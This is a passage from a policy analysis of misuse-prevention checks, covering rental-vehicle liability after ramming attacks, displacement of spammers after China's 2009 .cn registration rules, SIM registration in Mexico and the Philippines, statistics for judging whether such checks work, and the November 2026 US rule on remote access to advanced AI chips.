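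Both cases involve drivers who work through the platform, and a company has much more control over those drivers than over someone who hires a car for a weekend. But the cases illustrate a choice that lawmakers also face with rentals. If making a standard check is a complete defence, firms will make that check and perhaps no others, whereas if they have to pay for harm regardless of what they checked, they have a reason to look for anything that reduces it.

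### The New Orleans lawsuits

After a man drove a pickup hired through Turo into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day, victims filed two early lawsuits against the city and two contractors, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges City Failed to Protect Revelers in New Orleans Truck Attack* (2025). They alleged that the plans for protecting Bourbon Street had gaps and that contractors hadn't done the work in the order and manner agreed.

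This was a sensible choice of target in one respect. After Nice, London and Berlin, a city could foresee that somebody might drive into a crowd on a famous street, whereas Turo could hardly have foreseen that this customer, who had a clean record, would attack anyone. A barrier also works against any driver, whether the vehicle is hired, stolen or the driver's own.

Some victims have also tried to recover money from companies connected to the rental. The American Prospect reports that Cerasa's law firm is suing Travelers, Turo's insurer, and that he argues Turo should be legally accountable as if it owned the vehicles on its platform. Turo presents itself as a platform that connects owners with renters, not as a rental company.

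Cerasa's argument could backfire, because the Graves Amendment protects owners who are in the business of renting out vehicles, and a court that treated Turo as one might also give it that protection. The victims would then have to show that Turo itself had been negligent. Several states' car-sharing laws also protect platforms from liability based only on ownership. The facts reported so far don't make a strong case for negligent entrustment, unless Turo's risk score or its staff picked up something the company has not disclosed.

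### Does liability make owners careful?

Liability can prevent harm from customers who are visibly unfit, as its supporters argue. A clerk who knows that the firm may have to pay will be more reluctant to give keys to somebody who is drunk or has no licence. The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage firms to take precautions before a court orders them. Barber and colleagues list lawsuits, temporary closures and trauma to staff among the problems that suicides cause for shooting ranges, and some ranges changed their hire rules voluntarily.

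The reply that nobody can foresee an attack by a customer with a clean record is also right. As estimated earlier, the fuller check on every British van hire would cost about £23 million a year. Suppose that attackers use hired vans twice a year, as they did in 2017, and that each attack does £50 million of harm. The check would then have to prevent at least 23% of attacks to be worth its cost. If attackers behave like everyone else at the counter, twenty more minutes of questions are unlikely to prevent nearly that many. 2017 was also an unusually bad year, and with fewer attacks the check would have to prevent a larger share of them. Making firms liable would either make them pay for a check that rarely works or leave them to pay the damages and raise their prices.

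But the same firms could instead spend the money on automatic braking, which doesn't depend on recognising an attacker. It also prevents ordinary accidents, which cost insurers far more often. Liability without fault would give owners a reason to buy it even when no customer looks suspicious, whereas liability for negligent entrustment mainly gives them a reason to notice suspicious customers. For US rental firms, the Graves Amendment removed liability without fault but kept liability for negligent entrustment. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing crashes involving hired vehicles before and after 2005, both in states such as New York, which had held careful owners liable, and in states that never had.

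Basing liability on what a firm knew can also discourage it from checking its customers. A platform that scores its customers and rents to one with a poor score has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that never checked can say it had no reason to be suspicious. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every firm to do the same basic checks, but doing them might then become a complete defence, leaving firms no reason to do more.

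Insurance weakens the incentive further if it covers only a small part of the harm. In December 2025, New York cut the minimum liability cover for cars on platforms like Turo from $1.25 million to $75,000 for one injured person and $150,000 for two or more. The governor said this would make the cars more affordable while still protecting consumers adequately. Edward Ra, a state legislator who opposed the change, argued that cheap rentals with little insurance at stake would attract criminals. That may be true of some, but an attacker who expects to die has no reason to care about the policy limit. The limit matters to his victims because it caps what the insurer pays them. If New York's new minimum had been the only cover in New Orleans, it would have come to less than $11,000 for each of the 14 people killed, with nothing left for the injured.

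## Measuring whether checks prevent harm or move it elsewhere

On the assumptions made earlier, a fuller check on every British van hire would have to prevent at least 23% of attacks with hired vans to be worth its cost. It would be hard to tell whether it did, because someone refused by one firm can try another, steal a van or use their own car, and the first firm would still count the refusal as a success.

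Covert tests, such as GAO's purchases and the emails to firms that set up shell companies, measure how often a supplier applies a check to a suspicious customer. They can't show where a real criminal would go after a refusal. A before-and-after comparison measures how much misuse changed once the check began, but other things have usually changed over the same period. To detect displacement, researchers also need figures from suppliers that didn't introduce the check. If misuse falls at the supplier that introduced the check and rises by a similar amount elsewhere, the check has probably just moved it.

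A simple formula links these measurements:

share of harm prevented = share of attempts stopped × share of those stopped who find no equal substitute

Suppose a check stops 40% of attempts, and 70% of the people it stops switch successfully to something just as harmful. The other 30% give up or fail, so the check prevents 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the harm. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that it prevents 40%, more than three times the real figure.

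The substitute may also be less harmful, as when the London Bridge attackers used a van instead of a lorry. If *s* is the share of attempts stopped, *d* the share of stopped attempts that switch to a substitute, and *h* the ratio of the substitute's harm to the original's, the share of harm prevented is *s* × (1 − *d* × *h*). If substitutes were half as harmful, the same check would prevent 26% of the harm.

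### Where the spammers went

Someone who buys a domain name, such as example.com, is really leasing it, because they have to keep renewing it. A registry runs each ending, such as .cn for China or .ru for Russia, and retailers called registrars sell the names. Spammers use up names quickly, because email filters soon block any name that appears in spam.

From 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry, CNNIC, required anyone buying a .cn name to submit paperwork such as company credentials and a stamped seal, the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus (2009) reported. The new rules also restricted purchases by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. At the same time, the lowest price rose to 69 yuan (about $10), so a thousand names cost about $10,000. Through much of 2007 and 2008, a name had cost one yuan, and a spammer could buy a thousand for less than $150.

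In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked what spammers did next. They collected spam sent to decoy addresses between November 2009 and March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domain names it advertised. New .cn registrations almost disappeared within days. Spammers had rarely registered .ru names, but bought a burst of them in mid-December, and from mid-January bought as many as they once had in .cn. Registrations under .com, .net and .org stayed steady, and so did the total volume of spam. The rule stopped nearly all new .cn registrations by spammers, but it prevented almost no spam because nearly all of those spammers switched to .ru.

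The rule applied to new names, so for about six weeks spammers kept using the ones they already had. They then switched to .ru within a single week in late January. At the end of December, a count of registrations would have made the rule look very successful, while a count of .cn names in spam would have shown little change, and neither would have shown the move to .ru.

Some spammers switched to links on free web hosting services. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reports that these links became 25% more common in spam between 14 and 17 December. It also reports that .cn's share of spam fell below 20% that week, which seems to conflict with the six weeks of steady use. Liu and colleagues counted distinct names rather than shares, which may explain the difference. For much of December, a network of hijacked computers was also sending out large numbers of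 random .com addresses, which would have reduced .cn's share even if spammers were using as many .cn names as before.

The timing leaves little doubt that spammers moved to .ru, and separate data from the security company M86 support this. M86 found that .ru names later made up a third of the unique domains in spam, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. It is much less clear how much the document requirement contributed. Liu and colleagues emphasise the price, and describe .ru as the next cheapest ending. Spamhaus adds that many networks outside China had already begun to block emails with .cn links, which gave spammers another reason to leave. A trial that changed only the document requirement could have isolated its effect.

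The rule did help the registry. CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* reports that the share of abusive .cn names dropped sharply and trust in .cn improved. But total registrations fell below 4 million before recovering from 2011, helped by a change that let individuals register with personal ID. The article attributes the drop mainly to the loss of illicit names, which may be right, but higher prices and a demand for company papers would have driven away honest individuals too.

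### Taking names back from online pharmacies

Liu and colleagues also examined a case in which a supplier took domain names away from existing customers. In September 2010, the registrar eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies, to find customers who were selling drugs illegally. The researchers had a list of 14,286 .com names for online pharmacies that spam advertised in the following weeks. Only 1,223 (9%) were registered through eNom.

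eNom suspended 825 of the 1,223 and blocked their transfer to other registrars. Owners moved another 151 before eNom could do the same, including 100 that went to a single registrar over three days in October. Of the rest, 190 stayed active and 57 disappeared from the .com directory.

Of the eNom names, 72% were suspended or disappeared, but 47% of the pharmacy names at other registrars also disappeared before their registrations ran out. The 25-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the agreement's effect than the 72%, though still a rough one, because eNom's customers may have differed from other registrars' customers.

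Losing a name is worse for a spammer than being refused a new one, but most of the suspensions happened on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the spam that put the names on the list. Liu and colleagues cite research on another spam network in which the average name was in use for less than six days. Spammers had therefore probably finished using many of the names before they were suspended.

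### Compulsory SIM registration

Displacement is harder to measure when the misuse is a phone call, because researchers can't collect extortion calls the way they collect spam. Many governments still require identification to buy a prepaid SIM card, usually to fight crime or terrorism, and Mexico has tried this more than once.

Mexico introduced its first SIM card register in 2009 to reduce extortion and kidnapping. It repealed the register in 2011 because it had not served its purpose and had led to falsified data, according to *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*, by the law firm CMS. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) summarises the Senate's reasons, including a 40% rise in the number of extortion calls recorded each day and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010.

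These increases don't prove that the register was useless, since both crimes might have risen faster without it. The Senate's other reasons are more convincing, because they explain how criminals could get around the register by stealing a phone, giving false details or bringing in a SIM card from abroad. Operators sold cards through thousands of distributors, who could not always check what customers told them. A stolen identity could also lead the police to an innocent person. Biometric Update's *Mexico's national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances* reports that the register's database was also compromised and offered for sale on the black market.

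In 2021, Mexico's data protection institute decided to go to the Supreme Court to challenge a new phone register, this time with biometric data. Mexico returned to registration under a July 2025 law. Mexico News Daily's *Starting Friday, cell users in Mexico must link their phones* reports the government's argument that linking numbers to identities would reduce fraud, extortion and other crimes that rely on anonymous numbers.

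Registration began in January 2026. The regulator extended the deadline, then scheduled staggered cut-offs from 15 August that put up to 24 million lines at risk of suspension, according to El Imparcial's *Hasta 24 millones de líneas celulares quedarían suspendidas en México* (2026). The first cut-off left about 2.5 million users without service. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reports that the regulator expected to reactivate most of the lines within days, while customers complained that the operators' registration systems were failing. By 5 December, people had linked 107.8 million lines, more than the country's 103.2 million mobile users, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026).

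That total shows that most people complied, but it doesn't show whether the names are accurate or whether extortion fell. The staggered schedule could have provided better evidence. The first cut-off applied to numbers ending in zero, and the last digit of a phone number is unrelated to whether its owner is a criminal. The police could have compared extortion calls from those numbers with calls from numbers that still worked without registration. A fall in the first group and an equal rise in the second would have pointed to displacement.

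Early before-and-after figures can mislead, as they did in the Philippines. In March 2023, the telecoms regulator said that complaints about text scams had dropped from 1,500 a day to 100 since the country implemented its SIM registration law, according to Inquirer's *Text scam complaints drop since implementation of SIM registration law* (2023). But the deadline for registering was still more than six weeks away. The next year, an official admitted that the government had not foreseen how scammers would adapt, according to ABS-CBN's *Text scams continue despite SIM registration, DICT admits*. They had moved to messaging apps such as Viber and Messenger, and some used foreign SIM cards. The regulator later called registration "not a silver bullet", according to Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams*. A count of text complaints would not include a victim whom the same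 scammer reached through an app.

GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* maintains that there is no empirical evidence that compulsory SIM registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents mobile operators, which pay to register their customers, so it has an interest in making this claim. But others have reached similar conclusions. After the London bombings of July 2005, a British group that included police and intelligence agencies concluded that compulsory registration would bring investigators no significant new benefits. ENACT (2020), a research project on organised crime in Africa, also found no evidence that registration reduces crime, and the law journal article *Missed Connections* describes the evidence offered for registration as largely anecdotal.

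Few people seem to have tested registration well, so it may have effects that nobody has measured. The prices of verification codes suggest that registration might reduce bulk fraud, but it would do little to stop an extortionist who needs only one phone.

### How attackers get their vehicles

For vehicle attacks, the likely substitutes are easier to identify. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019), written for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, lists 184 attacks from the 1960s to September 2019, including attacks by mentally disturbed people as well as terrorists.

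| How the attacker got the vehicle | Attacks | Share of attacks | Deaths | Share of deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned it, or a relative did | 131 | 71% | 219 | 46% | 1.7 |
| Stole it | 17 | 9% | 30 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Hired it | 10 | 5% | 141 | 29% | 14.1 |
| Drove it for work | 8 | 4% | 39 | 8% | 4.9 |
| Hijacked it | 4 | 2% | 22 | 5% | 5.5 |
| Other or unknown | 14 | 8% | 30 | 6% | 2.1 |

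Hired vehicles stand out, but the attack in Nice caused 86 of their 141 deaths. Without that attack, they account for 14% of the remaining deaths, and their average falls to about six deaths per attack. (Jenkins and Butterworth give 5.1, but their counts imply 6.1.) The contrast is starker in developed countries, where hired vehicles were used in 7% of attacks but caused more than 60% of deaths, according to Jenkins and Butterworth's *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* (2025). The Nice attack accounts for much of that share too.

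Attacks with hired vehicles are deadlier, probably because people who hire a vehicle have usually planned the attack and can choose a larger vehicle than they own. A check on renters could stop them from hiring the larger vehicle, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of planning. Someone who has planned for weeks may also be more willing than most to steal or hijack a lorry.

Even if a check had stopped every attacker who hired a vehicle, and none had found another means, it would have prevented only 29% of the deaths, or 14% if the Nice attack is excluded. If it had stopped 40% of these attackers, and 70% of those stopped had found an equally deadly substitute, it would have prevented 12% of the deaths involving hired vehicles, or between 2% and 4% of all the deaths.

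The benefit could be larger if attackers who are refused a van use their own cars instead. Attacks with owned vehicles kill 1.7 people on average, against 6.1 for hired vehicles excluding the Nice attack, so the substitute attacks would kill about 27% as many people. The same check would then prevent 32% of the deaths from hired vehicles instead of 12%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because many attacks with owned cars are impulsive, and a careful planner would probably kill more people with the same car.

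Checks on renters also can't stop someone who steals a rental vehicle. In 2019, police in Maryland arrested a man who had stolen a rental van in Virginia and was allegedly planning to drive it into crowds near Washington. Jenkins and Butterworth credit the prompt report of the theft with preventing the attack. They support closer scrutiny of people who hire large vans and trucks, but they also call such checks difficult in *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025).

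### What a quiet year can show

Suppose that a country averages two attacks a year with hired vans. The government introduces a check, and there is one attack the next year. That drop alone would not show that the check had halved the danger, though ministers will be tempted to say so.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each yearly total when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If *λ* is the average yearly total, the probability of exactly *k* events in a year is *λ*ᵏ × *e*^(−*λ*) ÷ *k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

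| Attacks in the year | Probability if the check does nothing (average of two) | Probability if it halves attacks (average of one) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 37% |
| One | 27% | 37% |
| Two | 27% | 18% |
| Three or more | 32% | 8% |

If attacks average two a year without the check, one attack or none will occur in about 41% of years even when the check is useless. That rises to 74% if the check halves attacks, so a quiet year is only weak evidence that the check works. Even over five years, there is a 7% chance of five or fewer attacks, rather than the expected ten, if the check is useless.

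Researchers often want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If a check halved attacks, they would need about ten years of data for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. If it prevented 12% of attacks, they would need roughly 200 years, and the vehicles, the attackers and the check would all have changed long before then.

Real attacks are even harder to work with, because one seems to lead to others. Jenkins and Butterworth's yearly totals from 2014 to 2018 were 11, 19, 11, 36 and 35. If these followed a Poisson distribution, their variance (a measure of spread) should roughly equal their average, but it is nearly seven times as large. Quiet spells and surges are therefore more common than the table suggests.

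Death tolls vary even more. Jenkins and Butterworth find that the trend in deaths in developed countries since 2013 is slightly upwards if the Nice and Berlin Christmas market attacks are excluded, and downwards if they are included.

Governments also tend to introduce checks after unusually bad years, as Britain did after 2017. The following years would probably have been better anyway, so a before-and-after comparison is likely to make even a useless check look effective.

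### What a regulator could track instead

A regulator can learn more from events that happen often enough to count:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of covert testers, compared with refusals of ordinary customers | Whether staff apply the check and whom they turn away | Testers may not behave like criminals |
| Time and money a refused tester needs to get the same thing elsewhere | How easy displacement is | A determined attacker may pay almost anything |
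| Misuse at checked and unchecked suppliers over the same period | Whether misuse has moved | Suppliers may detect or report it differently |
| Time from first misuse to shut-off | Whether the supplier acts before the customer has finished | The supplier may not notice the first misuse |
| Honest customers refused, delayed or cut off | What the check costs the public | Many people leave without complaining |

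The second measure is easy to collect but surprisingly rare. A tester refused by one van firm could keep trying others until one accepts. The shell-company researchers similarly worked out how many firms a customer would have to approach.

Vehicle theft and payment fraud are also common enough that a regulator could measure a check's effect on them within months. But a check that stops thieves may not stop terrorists, so the regulator would still be guessing about any benefit against terrorism.

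A regulator could also introduce a check in stages, starting with towns or firms chosen at random. The towns or firms still waiting would show what would have happened without the check, as long as researchers also tracked customers moving to them. This works best for common kinds of misuse, since attacks are too rare to study even with a randomised trial.

Police files may be the most useful source on attacks themselves. For every attack and every plot they uncover, investigators could record which vehicles the attacker tried to get, why an attempt failed and what the attacker did next, as the London Bridge inquest established for Khuram Butt. There would be few cases, and they would leave out people who gave up before the police noticed them. But even thirty would give a rough estimate of how often attackers who fail to get one vehicle find another, the part of the formula that nobody currently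 knows.

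## Customer checks for rented computing power

The United States has controlled sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips could easily rent them in Malaysia or another country and use them over the internet, without any hardware entering China. The US controls largely did not restrict this kind of renting until 19 November 2026.

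A new US rule requires chip exporters and data centres to find out where a customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it before they supply a large amount of computing power. The rule combines a threshold, like the weight limits for lorries and aircraft, with an ownership check like those banks make. Whether this works depends on which firm does the checking, because there may be several between the company that makes a chip and the person who uses it.

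### From the chip maker to the user

Renting out a chip can involve many more companies than renting out a van, which usually goes from one rental firm to one customer. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry makes it, and a firm such as Dell builds it into a server. A buyer installs the server in a data centre, which may belong to another company. A cloud firm then rents out the computing power, sometimes to a reseller that rents it to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, accepts this division of roles in its guidance on who should apply for a data centre authorisation. BIS says that one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may provide the security or use the computing power.

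| Link in the chain | What it can usually see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who orders the chips, and how many | Where they go after a resale, and who rents them |
| Server maker | The buyer and the delivery address | Whether the buyer moves the servers on |
| Data centre owner | The machines, their power use and who enters the building | Who uses a tenant's machines from outside |
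| Cloud firm | The account, the payments, the number of chips and the hours | What the customer is computing, and who is behind a reseller |
| Reseller | The customer's name and contract | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |

Nvidia has the most power to refuse business, because it can cut off a data centre's supply of new chips, but it knows little about who uses the chips already installed there. A small reseller may know the user well, but it has much less to lose from a bad customer than Nvidia, and it earns nothing from a customer it turns away.

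A large cloud firm that owns its chips and sells directly to users can connect all of this information. When computing power is resold through several firms, each can truthfully name its own customer without anyone knowing who the final user is. Contracts can help by requiring every firm to disclose its customers to its supplier, but a reseller may not want to do this because the supplier could then approach those customers directly.

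### Rival companies and criminals

Governments have two reasons to want customer checks for rented computing power, and these call for quite different designs. One is to keep companies in rival states from training and running advanced AI models. The other is to catch criminals, who might use rented machines to guess passwords, attack a network or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

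A company training an advanced model needs a great many chips for months, so providers can identify it by setting a threshold on the amount of computing power rented. They can also afford to check such a customer thoroughly. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 1,000 chips for 90 days costs about $4.3 million, and a $10,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would add about 0.2%. In van rental, by contrast, a few minutes of a clerk's time uses up much of the profit.

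The check also relies on a fact rather than a prediction of anyone's behaviour. Investigators can establish where a company has its headquarters, even if the company tries to hide it. Such customers are also not rare, unlike terrorists among people hiring vans. If one in ten of the firms renting thousands of chips has a Chinese parent, most of the firms flagged by a reasonably accurate check will actually have one.

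Criminals are much harder to find this way. Renting eight chips for a day would cost $384 at the same price and might be enough to adapt an open-weight model. A threshold set for large training runs would miss that customer. A lower threshold would also cover huge numbers of students, researchers and small businesses, and the criminal could still use a stolen card or take over an honest customer's account. Quick identity checks, payment checks and alerts about odd behaviour are more useful against criminals than investigating who owns a company.

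### How renting stayed outside export law

In January 2009, the bureau published an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. An export meant sending someone goods, code or technology, and a customer who only used a machine received none of these. The bureau applied the same reasoning to software, so a foreign customer could use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it.

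This distinction makes sense if the worry is that a customer will copy or take apart the machine, but much less if the worry is what the customer will compute, because a rented chip does the same calculations as one the customer owns.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule aimed mainly at hackers. It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however little computing power they rented, and to find out who owned any that were companies. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, and the reporting requirement came from a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposed rule would have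 done little about a Chinese company renting from a Malaysian firm that owned its own chips.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the government set out conditions under which it might license some chip exports to China. One was that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. This leaves the checks to a Chinese company that US officials can't easily inspect.

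Also in January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The Act would let the government control remote use of a chip under export law, much as it controls shipment. In the days before the November rule, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said that this bill or something similar would probably move forward. The bill had still not become law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also for SemiAnalysis, listed it among legislation on the way.

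The administration acted without it. About a week before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. The press release from BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the department's staff, with writing the rule. This unusual arrangement leaves the bureau to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write.

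### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once and the government collects comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. It uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean artificial intelligence, though people in the field normally use the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's official text, adopts the term in a footnote from an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

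A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or pass them on abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign-based companies. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran or North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. Officials decide applications case by case.

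The rule's licence requirement attaches to the chips and depends on what the data centre will do with them. It therefore applies to chips that go abroad, and doesn't quite treat remote access as an export, although some news reports describe it that way. Wiley explains that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without entirely overturning it. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. This means that a customer refused by a data centre in Johor could, in principle, look for chips in Virginia instead.

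The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later starts supplying a large Chinese company, even if the original seller did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove them from the rule. Such continuing duties are hard to impose on someone who has bought a van, but a data centre needs spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, which the US government can later withhold.

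#### Knowing who the customer is

Exporters, foundries and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed places. This goes further than the test for a licence. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a cloud customer headquartered in Singapore, the supplier is supposed to find that out. But as the rule is written, the customer needs a licence only if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The supplier must then judge whether the Singapore office really runs the company or exists to pass the check.

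A headquarters test is simpler than the 25% ownership test that US banks use, and it catches the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company no matter how many firms lie in between. It is weaker against a company that moves its headquarters while the same people keep running it. A shell company could also hide its parent if the supplier simply accepts what the customer declares.

A supplier's liability depends on what it "knows", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts. This partly solves a problem with negligent entrustment, where a rental firm that never checks its customers can say it had no reason to be suspicious. An exporter that avoids asking who will use 5,000 chips may be treated as if it knew the answer. But a firm has a good defence if it asks, receives a convincing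 lie and keeps the paperwork.

#### The recommender exemption

Companies don't need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. BIS reasons that online retailers and social media companies don't create the same threat when they use chips this way. For example, a Chinese shopping site with customers across Southeast Asia doesn't need a licence to recommend products to them.

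This part of the rule is also the easiest to abuse, because the same chips can run a recommendation system one week and train a language model the next. A data centre that doesn't look at the customer's code or data has to rely on what the customer says, as a van rental clerk does. It could at least check whether the hardware fits the stated purpose, and ask more questions if a small online shop wants thousands of chips.

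#### Deadlines and the five added countries

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports. The grace period gives honest firms time to apply, but it also gives their customers three more months of computing.

Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. For years, operators had relied on the bureau's published view that remote use wasn't an export. If officials now punish them for acting on that view, other firms may hesitate to rely on official guidance, including guidance on how to comply with this rule.

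Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use them. The government sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to someone else. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

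This part of the rule uses location as a rough substitute for checking individual customers. It covers deals that a customer check might miss, such as a sale to a local firm that plans to smuggle the chips. But it also delays a Malaysian university or a Brazilian bank with no connection to China. The government says it may go further against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or downgrading their status under export rules.

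### What fits below 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. (The rules use whichever length gives the highest result.) Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

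For the newer B200, which has about 36,000 TPP, the limit is about 333 chips. Counting TPP is much better than counting chips, because a customer can't double the computing power it's allowed by renting newer chips.

To see what a customer could do with a cluster just below the line, divide 12,000,000 by 16. That gives a top speed of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training achieves 40% of this, or 3 × 10¹⁷. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds:

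3 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If the chips achieved 30% or 50% of their top speed instead, the total would be between 1.7 and 2.9 × 10²⁴. Here is how long the same cluster would need for some well-known amounts of training, based on figures that the developers and the EU have published:

| Amount of training | Computing | Time on a cluster just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | 12 days |
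| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024 | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| Level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 4 years |

DeepSeek's figure is for the H800, a version of the H100 that calculates just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The figure covers only the final training, not earlier experiments. Even so, a Chinese company could stay below the threshold at one data centre and, in less than half a year, repeat the training of a model that was among the world's best in late 2024.

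Such a model is far behind the best models of December 2026, which companies train with many times more computing power. The threshold is low enough to keep a company from training a leading model at one foreign site, but it does less to restrict running models. BIS wants to restrict that too, because a finished model can help with military planning or cyberattacks, but 750 chips are enough to run many copies of a capable open-weight model at once. A cluster just below the threshold will also become more useful every year as training methods improve.

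### Whose chips count towards the total

The threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre supplies to the listed companies, not to its total size. A site with 50,000 H100s needs no licence under this part of the rule if it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company and the rest to Europeans.

The count is per data centre, so it does not total everything one customer rents worldwide. It does include "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government will count them together.

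It is less clear whether a data centre has to add its Chinese customers together. BIS refers in its explanation to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately, and Wiley use the same wording. Morrison Foerster write of supply to "companies", which would fit a combined total, and recommend that the industry comment on how the counting works. The difference is easy to see with H100s:

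| Rental to companies with Chinese headquarters | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One company rents 800 chips at one site | 12.6 million | Yes |
| One company rents 500 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million together | Yes |
| One company rents 500 at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | Apparently not |
| Two unrelated companies rent 500 each at one site | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | Unclear |

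If the limit applies to each company separately, one data centre could rent 700 chips to each of 20 Chinese companies, or 14,000 in total, without a licence. If it applies to their combined total, a second company could push the first over the limit. Until the government clarifies this, a cautious operator will probably assume the combined total counts, especially as it already has the records.

GAO's investigators used the same trick, splitting an order across unlinked sites, to buy radioactive material. It works less well for training a large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A customer who splits a training run between two data centres has to connect them, which may make them "linked". But many jobs need no connection between sites. A company can run small experiments at one site, generate training data at another and answer its users' questions from a third.

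The rule also does not seem to limit how long a customer can rent. Someone who rents 750 H100s for a year uses four times as much computing power as someone who rents them for three months, but both remain below the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule instead allowed shipments totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year to any one recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. A buyer could not have avoided that limit by splitting one order into smaller ones, but might have done so by setting up extra recipients.

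To catch customers splitting orders between sites, someone would need a record of each Chinese company's rentals at every data centre. As a simpler first step, the bureau could collect the amounts that data centres rent to each listed company. If many were just below 12 million, that would be a strong sign that customers were dividing their orders to stay under the threshold.

### Intermediaries and smuggled chips

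Before November, the bureau's own opinions allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, so those that did were mostly not evading controls. Intermediaries mattered for getting the chips themselves into a company's hands despite the ban on selling them to China. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A seller may struggle to tell a legitimate Singapore cloud firm from a company buying for someone in China, because both place large orders and have a reason to keep their customers' names private.

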